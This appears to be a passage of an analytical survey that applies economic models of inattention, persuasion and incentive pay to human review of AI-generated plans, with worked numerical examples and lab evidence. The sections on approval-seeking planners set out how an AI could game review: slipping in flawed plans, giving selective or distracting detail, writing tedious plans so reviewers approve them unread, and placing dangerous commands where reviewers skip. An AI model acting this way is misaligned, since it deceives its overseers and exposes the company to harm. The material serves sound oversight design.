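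In *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Bloedel and Segal (2021) argue that the summarizer should generally pool plans with intermediate and high stakes and fully describe plans with low stakes. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel says the summarizer withholds information about "extreme" states and gives full information about "intermediate" ones. The two accounts agree if "intermediate" in the second refers to states where s is near zero, between the very good plans and the very bad ones. The reviewer then gets a plain recommendation for clear-cut plans and all the details for borderline ones.

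This is the opposite of what many people would do, since it gives the shortest summaries to the plans that matter most. An example shows why it can work. Suppose plans are worth +90, +30, −30 or −90, all equally common, and λ is 10. The reviewer can receive either the exact value of each plan or only a recommendation to approve or reject, which is always right:

| What the reviewer receives | Decision quality | Reading cost | Net value |
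|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 29.28 | 5.97 | 23.31 |
| A recommendation | 29.85 | 6.76 | 23.09 |

A reviewer who receives exact values reads carelessly when the stakes are only 30, and gets 4.7% of those plans wrong. A reviewer who receives only a recommendation can't rule out stakes of 90, so they read more carefully and get 0.25% of all plans wrong.

The example can also include plans worth +2 and −2, as common as the others. If the summarizer describes these new plans as they are and gives recommendations for the rest, mistakes reduce the average payoff by 0.40. If it gives recommendations for the new plans too, mistakes reduce the average payoff by 0.69. In the second case, the recommendation often concerns a plan where the verdict hardly matters, so the reviewer gives it less attention.

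In the model, a reviewer can misread even a one-word recommendation. This is more plausible if the recommendation is one of hundreds that the reviewer clicks through in a day, or if it comes at the end of a long message. Bloedel and Segal point out that a summarizer can't rely on recommendations alone, because a reviewer with limited attention will sometimes ignore them.

### A fixed hour or the freedom to stop

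Bloedel and Segal also show that full disclosure is always best if the reviewer has a fixed capacity for information. Such a reviewer has no reason to leave any of that capacity unused, so they want the best verdict, as the company does. They can ignore whatever isn't useful, and a fuller plan gives them more to choose from.

In the example with four kinds of plan, a reviewer who receives exact values takes in 0.597 nats per plan. If that were a fixed limit, switching to recommendations would increase the average loss due to mistakes from 0.72 to 1.17, because the reviewer could no longer save their attention for the plans worth +90 or −90. Recommendations helped earlier only because they led the reviewer to read more.

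A company that sets aside an hour for reviewing one plan, and can make sure the reviewer uses the full hour, should therefore provide the whole plan. Omissions can help only if the reviewer is free to stop early. If the hour covers twenty plans, full disclosure is still best for the twenty together, but someone who summarizes only one of them could improve the verdict on that plan by drawing the reviewer's attention away from the other nineteen.

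### Reading the message or learning about the plan

Bloedel and Segal model a reviewer who spends effort working out which message the summarizer sent, while Lipnowski and colleagues model one who spends effort learning the state, whatever form the messages take. Lipnowski and colleagues say the first kind of effort suits direct communication and the second suits the processing of available data. Reading a colleague's memo is direct communication, and searching through test logs is closer to processing available data.

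The two kinds of cost differ greatly when a message is only loosely connected to the state. Finding out for certain whether the one-page summary of the database plan has the gap about the backup takes 0.396 nats, but reduces uncertainty about the plan by only 0.062 nats. The rest is information about chance omissions by whoever wrote the page. At λ = 20, reading the page exactly costs 7.9 units under the first kind of cost and 1.24 under the second. The page improves the verdict by 3.05 units, so reading it exactly is worthwhile only under the second.

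Under the first kind of cost, reading the page less carefully still isn't worthwhile. The earlier condition for approving unread still applies, with V now the average payoff from approving after each version of the page. Its left side is about 0.98, below the limit of 1, so the reviewer should approve without opening the page. A message that stated outright whether the plan was flawed would still be worth reading, with a net value of 6.51. An unreliable summary is therefore a poor use of attention if the summary itself takes effort to understand.

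### Advice that comes before the reading

In the models so far, the reviewer can't learn more than the summarizer discloses, but most reviewers of AI plans can still open the full plan after reading the summary. Chen and colleagues study this case. The reviewer first gets advice that takes no effort to obtain, then decides how much effort to put into reading, and then gives a verdict.

They prove that with two states, such advice never lowers average decision quality, whatever the payoffs, the number of available verdicts or the posterior-separable cost. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt had already shown in *Human and Machine* (2024) that machine predictions don't harm decision quality in a narrower case, with two states, two actions, equal rewards for both kinds of correct answer and an entropy cost.

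With two states, a summary stops the reviewer from reading only if it leaves them at least as sure as their own reading would have, so it doesn't make their decisions worse. In the database plan at λ = 50, a reviewer without the summary reads until they put the chance of a flaw at 2.8% or 20%, and their decision quality is about 6.1. The one-page summary, given for free, moves their estimate to about 1.2% or 30%. Both are past the points where they would have stopped, so they read nothing more, and decision quality rises to 7.55.

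With three states, advice can settle the question that made reading worthwhile but leave another open. Chen and colleagues' example is about a medical treatment, but it applies equally to plans. Suppose 30% of plans are modestly useful (a payoff of 1 if approved), 60% are harmful (−3), and 10% are excellent (3). Rejection has a payoff of 0, and λ is 1. A program then flags every excellent plan and no others.

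| Type of plan | Plans per 1,000 | Approved without the flag | Approved with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 300 | 133 | 0 |
| Harmful | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| Excellent | 100 | 86 | 100 |

Without the flag, the reviewer reads every plan to some extent. With it, they read none, approving the flagged plans and rejecting the rest. Decision quality falls about 18%, from 0.364 to 0.300, even though the flag is never wrong. The reviewer's net value still rises from 0.120 to 0.300, because they no longer spend 0.244 per plan on reading.

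Reading was worthwhile because the reviewer might find an excellent plan, and it also turned up many modest ones. Once the program has flagged the excellent plans, the best the reviewer can find among the rest is a modest plan, and two thirds of the rest are harmful, so the reviewer stops reading them. The decision is close. If the attention cost fell by about 7%, the reviewer would start reading unflagged plans again.

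The flag saves the reviewer 0.244 units of reading effort but lowers decision quality by 0.064 units. A company that bears more than about 26% of the reviewer's reading effort should therefore still want the flag.

The same problem can occur when the reviewer would normally approve. If the payoffs from approving change sign, 60% of plans are worth 3, 30% do a little harm (−1) and 10% do serious harm (−3). A perfect alarm for the seriously harmful plans leads the reviewer to approve everything else unread. They then miss all the slightly harmful plans, about 44% of which they caught before, and decision quality falls from 1.564 to 1.500. This situation is probably more common for AI plans, since most of them are fine, and any company would likely want a perfect alarm for the worst ones.

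### When the reviewer looks at the wrong distinction

Advice can also make verdicts worse by shifting the reviewer's attention to something less important, even if the reviewer keeps reading. Chen and colleagues give an example with four categories. Suppose these are four specialists, and a reviewer must send each plan to one of them. Three handle serious problems, and choosing the right one is worth 30. The fourth handles routine matters, and choosing it correctly is worth 5. Each serious problem occurs in 12.7% of plans, the other 62% are routine, and λ is 100.

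Without advice, the reviewer tries only to tell the three serious problems apart and never chooses the routine specialist. Suppose advice marks 80% of plans as more likely to be routine, which raises the chance that each of them is routine from 62% to 70%. The reviewer then sends about 85% of those plans to the routine specialist and makes less effort to tell the serious problems apart. Average decision quality falls from 4.594 to 4.567.

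That loss is only 0.6%, and it occurs only under narrow conditions. Chen and colleagues prove that, with an entropy cost, advice can't reduce decision quality in sorting problems like this one if there are only three categories or if all categories are equally important. The flag for excellent plans seems more worrying than this example because it does more damage and needs only three states and an ordinary approve-or-reject choice.

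### Better and clearer advice

More informative advice doesn't always lead to better decisions. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some advice harms decision quality, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it.

Suppose the program that flags excellent plans at first checks only some plans, and the reviewer can see which ones. Each plan it checks lowers average decision quality, from 0.364 if it checks none to 0.300 if it checks all of them. Its developers then improve it so that it reports the exact type of some plans. Decision quality rises again, returning to 0.364 when the program reports the exact type of about 21% of plans and reaching 0.600 when it does so for all of them. A company that tested each small improvement separately might give up before reaching 21%.

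This kind of harm is easy to produce when the reviewer has a safe option. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the reviewer has three possible actions, which could be moving to database A, moving to database B or patching the old system. Patching is always worth 3, the right database is worth 6 and the wrong one is worth −12. There is a 70% chance that B is right, a 20% chance that A is right and a 9% chance that neither suits the company, in which case moving to either is worth 1. Without advice, the reviewer investigates and always chooses one of the new databases, which gives a decision quality of 5.36.

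Now suppose that half the time advice makes the reviewer 94% sure that B is right, and half the time it leaves them with a 39% probability that A is right and 46% that B is. In the second case, the reviewer chooses the patch about 91% of the time. Decision quality falls to 4.42, compared with 5.72 under perfect information. The patch is a cautious compromise, and Whitmeyer showed that such options can make information less valuable. Here, advice that raises doubts leads the reviewer to choose the patch when they would otherwise have investigated.

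Making advice easier to understand can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues extend their model to a reviewer who has to spend effort interpreting the advice before using it. In one example, decision quality is 3.47 if interpretation is free and 3.71 if it takes so much effort that the reviewer ignores the advice and investigates alone. Quality is lowest, about 3.45, between these extremes, when the reviewer understands the advice only vaguely but still well enough to be discouraged from reading further.

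The reviewer isn't making a mistake in any of these cases. With an entropy cost, free advice never lowers net value, because the reviewer can still read as before with no more effort on average. So if decision quality falls, the reviewer must also be spending less effort on reading. Companies that introduce summaries can therefore check whether reviewers read less afterwards, which would be a warning sign, though not proof of harm.

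If the effort of reading is measured differently, the reviewer can lose as well. Chen and colleagues give an example with the same three payoffs but a quadratic measure of uncertainty. Advice reduces decision quality from 1.113 to 0.863 and net value from 0.629 to 0.496. The advice mixes up harmful and excellent plans, and under the quadratic measure it can increase the effort needed for the reading that the reviewer would have done without it.

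### Choosing what to put in the summary

If the summarizer can work out the right verdict with certainty, it should report that verdict, and the reviewer doesn't need to read anything else. The difficult choices arise when the summarizer can work out only part of the answer and the reviewer would have to find out the rest.

In the example where most plans are harmful, suppose the company can have a program that flags half of the harmful plans instead of one that flags all the excellent ones. The chance of an unflagged plan being harmful falls from 60% to about 43%, and the reviewer keeps reading unflagged plans:

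| Program | Decision quality | Reading cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.364 | 0.244 | 0.120 |
| Flags every excellent plan | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Flags half of the harmful plans | 0.453 | 0.223 | 0.231 |

A company that looks only at verdicts should choose the program that flags harmful plans, but the reviewer would prefer the other program. If companies choose tools by asking reviewers which they like, they may end up with tools that lead reviewers to stop reading.

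The two flags have different effects because they move the expected payoff of approving an unflagged plan in opposite directions. Before any flag, approving a plan unread has an expected payoff of −1.2. The flag for excellent plans lowers that to −1.67 for the remaining plans, so rejecting them looks safer and reading them looks less useful. The flag for harmful plans raises it to −0.43, closer to the point where the reviewer is undecided and information is most valuable. As a rough guide, if a line in a summary makes the usual verdict look safer for every plan without that line, the reviewer will probably read less of those plans.

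Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether brief recommendations, confidence flags and summaries of explanations lead people to skip later tests or checks that matter for the decision. For the database plan, a company could record how often reviewers open the commands in steps 11 and 12, with and without a one-page summary. It would still need to find out which approved plans were flawed.

The summarizer could also withhold the flag until the reviewer has given a first verdict, but this works only if the reviewer doesn't know a flag is coming or has to read the plan anyway. A reviewer who expects a perfect flag for excellent plans has no more reason to read the plan before seeing the flag than after.

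### If the reviewer isn't a perfect Bayesian

All of these results assume a reviewer who knows exactly how the summarizer chooses its messages and draws the right conclusion from each one, including the absence of a flag. Few real reviewers can do that, and it isn't obvious that their verdicts would improve if they could.

Suppose the reviewer in the example with the flag for excellent plans infers nothing from a missing flag. They approve flagged plans and read the others exactly as they did before the program arrived. Decision quality is then about 0.407, compared with 0.364 without a flag and 0.300 for the perfect Bayesian. The error helps the company because the reviewer keeps reading. A reviewer could also make the opposite error, such as taking the absence of an alarm as proof that a plan is safe, and stop reading sooner than the theory predicts. A later section covers experiments on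 how people respond to advice and explanations.

Reviewers may also learn what a message means from experience. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies receivers who learn from past data, and finds that a sender may give them too little information even when both want exactly the same thing. In one example, four specialized actions do well under perfect information but badly when the receiver makes mistakes, while one general action does fairly well in most states. A plan summary with thirty risk categories may be more accurate than one with three, but a reviewer who has seen a category only once has little idea what it means. An honest summarizer might therefore reasonably prefer the three categories at first.

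The pooled recommendations in Bloedel and Segal's model work only if the reviewer trusts the summarizer to keep to its rule. Bloedel and Segal find that even a summarizer who shares the reviewer's goals is tempted to exaggerate, since calling a moderate-stakes plan "critical" gets it read more carefully. A reviewer who expects this discounts the word. In their model, the summarizer can then truthfully convey at most whether approving the plan is better or worse than rejecting it. Details about borderline plans would have improved the verdicts, but the reviewer can no longer believe them.

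## Planners who want approval and reviewers who bear the cost of reading

The summarizer in the last section chose its reports to help the reviewer reach the right verdict. A planner may instead choose its reports to get as many plans approved as possible, for example because its training rewarded approval. The reviewer's interests can also differ from the company's, since the reviewer has to do the reading but the company loses the database if the reviewer approves a bad plan.

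### What a planner can gain by choosing what to report

Suppose the planner's work is now much worse, and 30% of plans are fatally flawed. The payoffs are still +10 and −100, so approving a plan unread has an expected payoff of 7 − 30 = −23, and a reviewer who learns nothing rejects every plan. If the planner's recommendations were perfectly honest, the reviewer would approve 70% of plans and gain an average of 7 units per plan.

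The planner can do better. Suppose it recommends every sound plan and 7 out of every 30 flawed ones, and the reviewer knows it follows this fixed rule. Out of a thousand plans, it recommends 700 sound ones and 70 flawed ones. One recommended plan in eleven is flawed, which is the reviewer's threshold, so the reviewer is just willing to approve. The planner wins approval for 77% of its plans, although only 70% are sound. The reviewer gains 7,000 units from the sound plans and loses 7,000 on the flawed ones, so the recommendation is worth nothing to them.

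Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 model by Kamenica and Gentzkow. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) starts from that model. The reviewer knows the rule and draws the right conclusion from it, so they aren't fooled. High stakes give the reviewer some protection. The planner can slip in only one flawed plan for every ten sound ones, because a disaster does ten times as much harm as a success does good. If the harm from a lost database were only 30, the planner could slip in one for every three and win approval for 93% of plans.

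A planner with a good record has the simpler strategy of leaving the summary empty. This is the planner's best option because, at the usual 5% flaw rate, a reviewer who learns nothing approves every plan.

### When the reviewer has to make an effort

The 77% rule stops working as soon as reading takes any effort. The recommendation is worth nothing to the reviewer, so they reject every plan without reading it. To get any approved, the planner has to make the recommendation useful enough to be worth reading.

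Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, models a reader who learns something only by making an effort. Effort here is the probability that the message gets through at all. Suppose that an effort of e takes ce²/2 units from the reviewer, and that a reviewer who misses the message rejects the plan. If the message is worth v, the reviewer chooses e = v/c, up to a maximum of 1. The planner then does best as follows:

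| Difficulty of reading, c | Flawed plans recommended | Plans approved | Reviewer's net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 77% | 0 |
| 3 | 13% | 74% | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0% | 70% | 3.5 |
| 14 | 0% | 35% | 1.75 |

The reviewer does worst when reading takes no effort. As reading gets harder, the planner has to be more honest to keep the reviewer's attention, until at c = 7 it recommends only sound plans. Above c = 7, the planner can't become any more honest, and the reviewer misses some of its messages.

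Bloedel and Segal also find that, with two states, a planner that wants approval provides more information when attention is costly than when it is free. This effect can be strong under the entropy cost from earlier sections. At λ = 20, a reviewer who has the whole plan, and whose attention cost depends only on how much they learn about its soundness, approves about 24% of plans. The planner can raise that share by less than a tenth of a percentage point by withholding a little information. At λ = 1, withholding a little raises the share from 70% to about 74%.

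So a planner with a poor record benefits from plans that are easy to read. A planner with a 5% flaw rate benefits from text tedious enough that the reviewer approves every plan unread, instead of reading them and rejecting some.

### Detail as a distraction

With more than two kinds of plan, a planner can also gain by giving too much detail. Bloedel and Segal show that it may describe bad plans at length, the ones on which it and the reviewer want different verdicts.

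The last section's example had plans worth +90, +30, −30 and −90, all equally common, with λ at 10. When the planner gave a correct recommendation for every plan, the reviewer made mistakes only 0.25% of the time. Suppose the planner still says only "approve" for the good plans but reports the exact value of each bad one. The reviewer knows that the worst plans now have a separate label, and so reads reports of −30 less carefully. They approve 4.9% of the plans worth −30, about twenty times as many as before. Total approvals rise from 50% to 51.1%, and decision quality falls from 29.85 to 29.55. At λ = 20, the reviewer approves 20% of the plans worth −30, compared with 4.7% when they get only recommendations.

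All of the extra detail is true. Bloedel gives the example of an online retailer that wants revenue and so gains when its product information leads shoppers to buy low-quality goods by mistake.

Dall'Ara's planner often does best by hiding the differences among favorable states, so it sends the same short message for excellent plans and merely passable ones. In both models, a planner that wants approval can be terse about good plans and open about bad ones, so a reviewer shouldn't take a frank account of a bad plan as proof that the planner is honest about its other plans.

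An honest summarizer might also recommend a clear-cut plan in one line, as the last section explained, and write pages of detail about a borderline one, so the length of a summary is not evidence of honesty. The reviewer would learn more by reading some recommended plans in full.

### Recommendations without a fixed rule

All of these strategies require the planner to stick to its rule. In the 77% example, it must report 23 of every 30 flawed plans as flawed, even though calling them sound would get them approved. A company that sends thousands of plans through the same system can estimate the system's rule from the results, but it can't do that for a new system or a new kind of plan.

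Without a fixed rule, an honest summarizer can tell the reviewer at most whether to approve, as the last section explained, but a planner that cares only about approval can't convey even that. If "approve" won more approvals than "reject", the planner would say "approve" every time, and the reviewer would learn nothing from it. At a 30% flaw rate the reviewer would then reject everything, and the planner would win far fewer approvals than with an honest rule.

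Most planners probably value approval for its own sake but also care about the reviewer's payoff, a case that Bloedel and Segal allow for. If a planner shares the reviewer's payoffs and gets a bonus of 20 for each approval, it still prefers to reject a plan that would lose the database, because 20 − 100 is negative. The reviewer can therefore believe its recommendation about fatal flaws. But the planner would also recommend a plan that does 15 units of harm, so the reviewer can't rely on its recommendation to rule out smaller problems.

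### Two planners competing for one approval

A company could ask two planners for competing plans, as in Drexler's open agency. Jain and Whitmeyer study two parties who each promote their own option to someone who must choose one. Their main example is a doctor deciding between two drugs. They cite an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month of research relevant to general practice. Drug companies can therefore expect doctors to take shortcuts.

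In the model, a good option is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and each is good with probability μ, independently of the other. The reviewer can ignore any part of what a planner discloses. The cost of reading is k times the average squared distance between the reviewer's estimates before and after. With one planner, full disclosure is never the outcome. With two, it is an equilibrium if and only if k is above 1/2 and

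1/(4k) ≤ μ ≤ 1 − 1/(4k).

A planner has less reason to withhold information when reading takes effort. At k = 1 and μ = 1/2, the reviewer reads one plan until their estimate of the chance that it is good reaches 25% or 75%. At 75% they choose that plan, and at 25% they choose the other one unread. If the first planner withholds something, the reviewer can learn just as much by reading the rival's plan instead, and Jain and Whitmeyer show that the first planner gains nothing by withholding. When reading takes no effort, a planner can gain by withholding, because the reviewer also checks the rival's plan and may reject it.

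If 30% of plans are flawed, k must be at least 0.83, and if 5% are flawed, it must be at least 5. The reviewer must also have no attractive third choice, but rejecting both migrations is often attractive. Two copies of the same AI model would probably make the same mistakes, which violates the independence assumption. Even when all the conditions hold, there is another equilibrium in which both planners disclose nothing and the reviewer picks a plan blindly.

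A critic that argues against a single plan is a different arrangement, and this theorem doesn't cover it.

### Reading at random

A reviewer can also discourage shortcuts by making it hard to predict which parts they will read. Suppose a planner gains b by taking a shortcut, such as leaving out a tedious test, but loses f if the reviewer finds it. If the reviewer reads that step with probability r, the shortcut has an expected payoff of

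(1 − r)b − rf,

which is zero or less when r ≥ b/(b + f). With b = 1 and f = 3, the reviewer needs to read the step at least 25% of the time. Someone who can read only three steps of a twelve-step plan can achieve this for every step by drawing the three at random.

Reviewers who always read the same three steps do as much work as those who vary which three they read, but the planner can take shortcuts in the other nine without risk. The search-theory rule for dividing reading time has the same weakness. It works if flaws are accidental, but a planner that knows reviewers will skip the naming scheme can put a dangerous command there.

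The reviewer should read a part more often when a shortcut there is more tempting to the planner. If f is 6 and shortcuts in deleting, copying and moving traffic gain the planner 6, 3 and 2, the reading probabilities should be 50%, 33% and 25%, or about 1.1 parts per plan on average. The company's losses matter only if the reviewer can't read enough to deter every shortcut and has to choose which ones to tolerate.

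Deterrence also undermines itself, because a reviewer who never finds a shortcut has no reason to keep reading, and the planner then gains by taking shortcuts again. Suppose reading a step takes 2 units of effort and finding a shortcut there saves 100. In equilibrium, the planner takes the shortcut in 2% of plans, just enough to make reading worthwhile, and the reviewer reads with probability b/(b + f), where b is the planner's gain from an undetected shortcut and f is the penalty for a detected one. A harsher penalty therefore reduces reading but leaves the rate of shortcuts at 2%. The company can do better by choosing steps at random and requiring the reviewer to read them even when earlier readings found nothing.

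The formula assumes that reading a step always reveals the shortcut. If reading reveals it only 60% of the time, the 25% in the first example becomes about 42%. The formula also assumes that the company can impose a loss the planner will act to avoid. Rejecting the plan may be enough, but rejection is no penalty if the plan would have failed without the shortcut.

### Paying someone to look for rare errors

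The company can use a lottery to choose which steps the reviewer reads, but it usually can't see whether they read them carefully. As an earlier section showed, even a reviewer with the same payoffs as the company should read a more reliable planner's plans less, but a hired reviewer may stop reading much sooner.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI errors become rarer, the pay needed to get people to check consistently rises sharply. A firm may then limit its use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

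Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. An AI system makes an error with probability p. A worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs them c(e) and which the firm can't see. If there is an error, the worker corrects it with probability q(e), so the final output is right with probability

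1 − p(1 − q(e)).

If the firm pays R for each correct output, the worker chooses the effort at which

Rp·q′(e) = c′(e).

The p on the left is the source of the trouble, because extra effort raises the worker's pay only when the AI system has made an error. With q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, this gives e = Rp, so full effort requires R = 1/p. Suppose an error that gets through loses the firm 10,000 units:

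| AI error rate | Pay for full checking, per output | Expected loss without checking | Firm's lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 500 | 20 |
| 2% | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

The firm's costs rise fivefold as the AI system's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and below 1% the firm gives up on checking. It would rather have a system that fails 5% of the time than one that fails 0.5%. Full effort costs the worker only 0.5 units per output, but nearly all of the worker's pay is for answers the system had already got right.

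Yin and colleagues prove that even under more elaborate schemes, the required pay grows without limit as the error rate p falls towards zero. Their proof covers any rule that depends only on which outputs were correct and never pays less for a correct one, including random spot checks, agreement with other workers and bonuses for long runs without a mistake. The lower bound they prove for these schemes grows much more slowly, though. For a risk-neutral worker, it rises with the logarithm of 1/p, so it only doubles when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%.

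### Fines, authority and beliefs

The paradox arises only if pay can't be negative. If the firm could fine the worker 1/p for each missed error, the worker would make full effort and so never miss an error or pay the fine. The firm would need to pay only 0.5 units to compensate the worker for the effort. But at an error rate of 0.01% the fine would have to be 10,000 units, and few employees could pay for a lost database.

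Liability for companies is more realistic. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh ask whether the developer or the operator should be liable for harm an AI system does. They find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. A liable operator still has to get its employees to read the system's plans.

Authority over the decision can motivate people too. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which a firm may let people decide even when the AI system would decide better, because people are more attentive when the decision is theirs. In that model too, a better AI system can leave the firm worse off. A reviewer has little of this motivation if a manager routinely overrules their rejections.

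Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, a worker divides limited capacity among projects, so effort saved on one goes into another. As long as the worker judges the AI system's ability correctly, a better system always improves their combined performance. A worker who overrates the system withdraws too much effort, and combined performance can then fall over some range as the system improves.

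Underrating the AI system only slows the gains. It can even raise the firm's profit, because the firm pays for the system on every project and workers would otherwise take on more projects than the firm wants. The firm has a clear reason to correct reviewers who overrate the system, but may be content not to correct those who underrate it.

### Concentrating or planting the errors

Wharton recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the model, this could greatly reduce the pay needed for full checking. Suppose 1% of plans have errors, all of them in a tenth of plans that the reviewer can recognize. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so full checking there requires pay of 10 units per plan. That averages 1 unit over all plans, compared with 100 before. This works only if the reviewer can tell which plans are risky.

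In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to let AI take a task "an incredibly powerful skill". He also recommends making inspection faster or easier. Halving the effort of inspection halves the required pay, but that pay still grows as 1/p.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. With probability ρ, the firm shows the worker a wrong AI output whose correct answer it knows, and pays a bonus b if the worker corrects it. In the same example, effort becomes e = ρb, which doesn't depend on p. If 5% of outputs have planted errors and the bonus is 20, the worker makes full effort for an average bonus of 1 unit per output, however reliable the AI system is. An ordinary spot check can't do this, because the output it checks was nearly always right to begin with.

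The firm can alter the AI system's output to create these errors, or reuse real mistakes that people corrected earlier. Altered outputs are easy to produce in quantity but may not resemble natural mistakes, while a reliable system makes few real mistakes to reuse. Yin and colleagues argue that a worker should generally have to check an output to find out whether it is a test, and they suggest mixing the two kinds of error to make tests harder to spot.

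Their main application is data labeling, where the worker has to supply the correct label. Approving or rejecting plans is different, because a reviewer could collect every bonus by rejecting every plan without reading it. The firm would have to pay only when the reviewer names the flaw, or also test the reviewer with plans it knows to be sound. It would also need a reliable way to stop a plan with a planted flaw from going ahead if the reviewer approves it.

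The choice of planted flaws also affects what reviewers check. If every planted flaw is a deletion placed before the backup check, the bonus pays reviewers to look at those two steps. A reviewer could catch every planted flaw and still miss that a plan puts a server in a country where the company can't legally store its records.

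## Controlled experiments on how people choose what to read

The models predict that a reviewer reads more when the stakes rise, less when flaws are rare, and nothing when reading couldn't change the verdict. Economists have tested predictions like these in laboratories and, less often, on people doing their ordinary work. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer and can easily count mistakes and see what makes them more common.

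These experiments use short, artificial tasks, and none asked anyone to approve a long AI plan. Most test whether people ration attention sensibly when they know the prior and have only one thing to find out, which is an easier problem than most reviewers face.

### Do people look harder when more is at stake?

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed 52 students screens with a hundred red and blue balls. Each screen had either 49 or 51 red ones, with equal probability, and the students had to say which. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, where each point was a 1% chance of winning $40. Each student saw 50 screens at each reward.

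Accuracy rose from 67% when the reward was 5 points to 75% when it was 95 points. People seem to look only slightly harder when the reward is higher. One reason the effect is small may be that only one of the 200 screens, drawn at random, counted for payment, so a correct answer was worth on average about one cent at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest.

About 81% of the students showed no significant departure from the general theory, which allows any cost of attention. This test is lenient, because a student whose accuracy never changed would also pass it. The students differed a lot. Some were right about half the time whatever the reward, and some were nearly always right even for 5 points. If reviewers differ as much, raising the stakes will change the behavior of only some of them.

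### Fixed capacity or a price

These results bear on whether people can give a task more attention by making more effort, or whether their attention has a fixed limit, as Sims's original model assumes. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out that if the limit is fixed, accuracy in such tasks should be the same whatever the reward. They tested this on data from three earlier studies, including Dean and Neligh's.

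A fixed limit on attention could not explain the results of the task with the balls, or of a second task in which people saw 24 shapes and had to say whether more of them had seven sides or nine. Accuracy in the second task rose from 63% when a correct answer earned one point toward a $10 prize to 68% when it earned 32 points. The effect of rewards was largest in a third task, in which 81 people had to say whether a screen held 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots. They were right about 24 percentage points more often when the reward was in the top quarter than when it was in the bottom quarter.

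The same 81 people also judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. Higher rewards made almost no difference here. Caplin and colleagues suggest that a fixed limit may describe tasks like this one, where extra effort doesn't help the way recounting helps with dots.

Plans contain both kinds of question. Checking whether the deletion in step 11 comes before the backup test is like counting dots, because a reviewer who checks more carefully will get it right. Judging whether a week is long enough to run the two databases side by side may be more like judging an angle. Raising the stakes should help with the first question, but the second probably needs a more experienced reviewer or a trial run.

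### The case against the entropy cost

When two states are equally likely and carry equal rewards, accuracy at one reward level determines λ in the entropy model, and λ then determines accuracy at every other level. If λ is set to match the 67% accuracy that Dean and Neligh's students achieved at 5 points, the model predicts over 99% at 40 points, but the students achieved 71%. To match their accuracy at each reward level, λ would have to rise from about 7 points at the lowest to about 86 at the highest, although the task never changed.

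Averages can exaggerate how weakly students respond to rewards. If half the students always guessed and the other half always counted, average accuracy would be 75% at every reward, and the group would seem not to respond at all. So Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than the entropy model predicts, and only 8 showed a significantly stronger one.

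The fit improves greatly if the cost rises faster than the amount of information. In one version that matches these data well, doubling the information multiplies its cost by about 19. Replacing entropy with a different measure of uncertainty works equally well, so this experiment can't show which change is right. Either way, the entropy model overstates how much accuracy improves when the stakes rise. It predicted that doubling both payoffs of the database plan would lead the reviewer to catch almost every flawed plan, but real reviewers would probably improve much less.

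The second problem is that some states are harder to tell apart than others. In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, 23 people could win $10 by correctly saying whether a screen had more than 50 red balls. The number of red balls ranged from 41 to 60 at the widest. Accuracy rose by about 3.2 percentage points for each ball further from 50. With an entropy cost, it should be the same for 51 red balls as for 60, because the same answer earns the same reward.

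In a more extreme comparison, Maćkowiak and colleagues note that it is much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90. They add that the two would be equally easy for someone who could ask a knowledgeable person which color was more common. They therefore expect entropy to work better where people can ask exactly the question they want, and worse where they have to rely on their eyes, as a reviewer does when reading forty pages.

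Reviewers who read a plan can still miss a flaw if the plan looks like a sound one. Dean and Neligh's results suggest that reviewers will miss two commands in the wrong order, which barely change the plan's text, far more often than a missing backup section, which removes a whole page, even when both flaws would do the same damage.

Maćkowiak and colleagues also mention a 1977 experiment in which people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual part of the screen. Search theory predicts this pattern, since people put less effort into searching where they don't expect to find anything, whereas an entropy cost predicts that location shouldn't matter.

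In the abstract of the version published in 2023, Dean and Neligh still reject a cost proportional to entropy, but they find that people adjust their attention as the general theory predicts. Entropy is still useful for predicting which way a reviewer's behavior should change, though the percentages it gives deserve less trust.

### Rare flaws and missed flaws

The prediction that matters most for a reliable planner is that people look less closely when one state is unlikely. Dean and Neligh tested it on 54 people, using 47 or 53 red balls and a $10 prize for a correct answer. The chance of 47 ranged from 50% to 85%, and participants knew it. The last two columns here combine their averages:

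| Chance of 47 red balls | Screens with 53 mistaken for 47 | Correct overall | Correct if always answering 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 74% | 50% |
| 60% | 38% | 78% | 60% |
| 75% | 40% | 83% | 75% |
| 85% | 51% | 85% | 85% |

A screen with 53 red balls can stand for a flawed plan. As these screens became rarer, the share that participants missed rose from 29% to 51%, but the total number missed fell because there were fewer to miss. This roughly matches what the theory predicts for a planner that improves.

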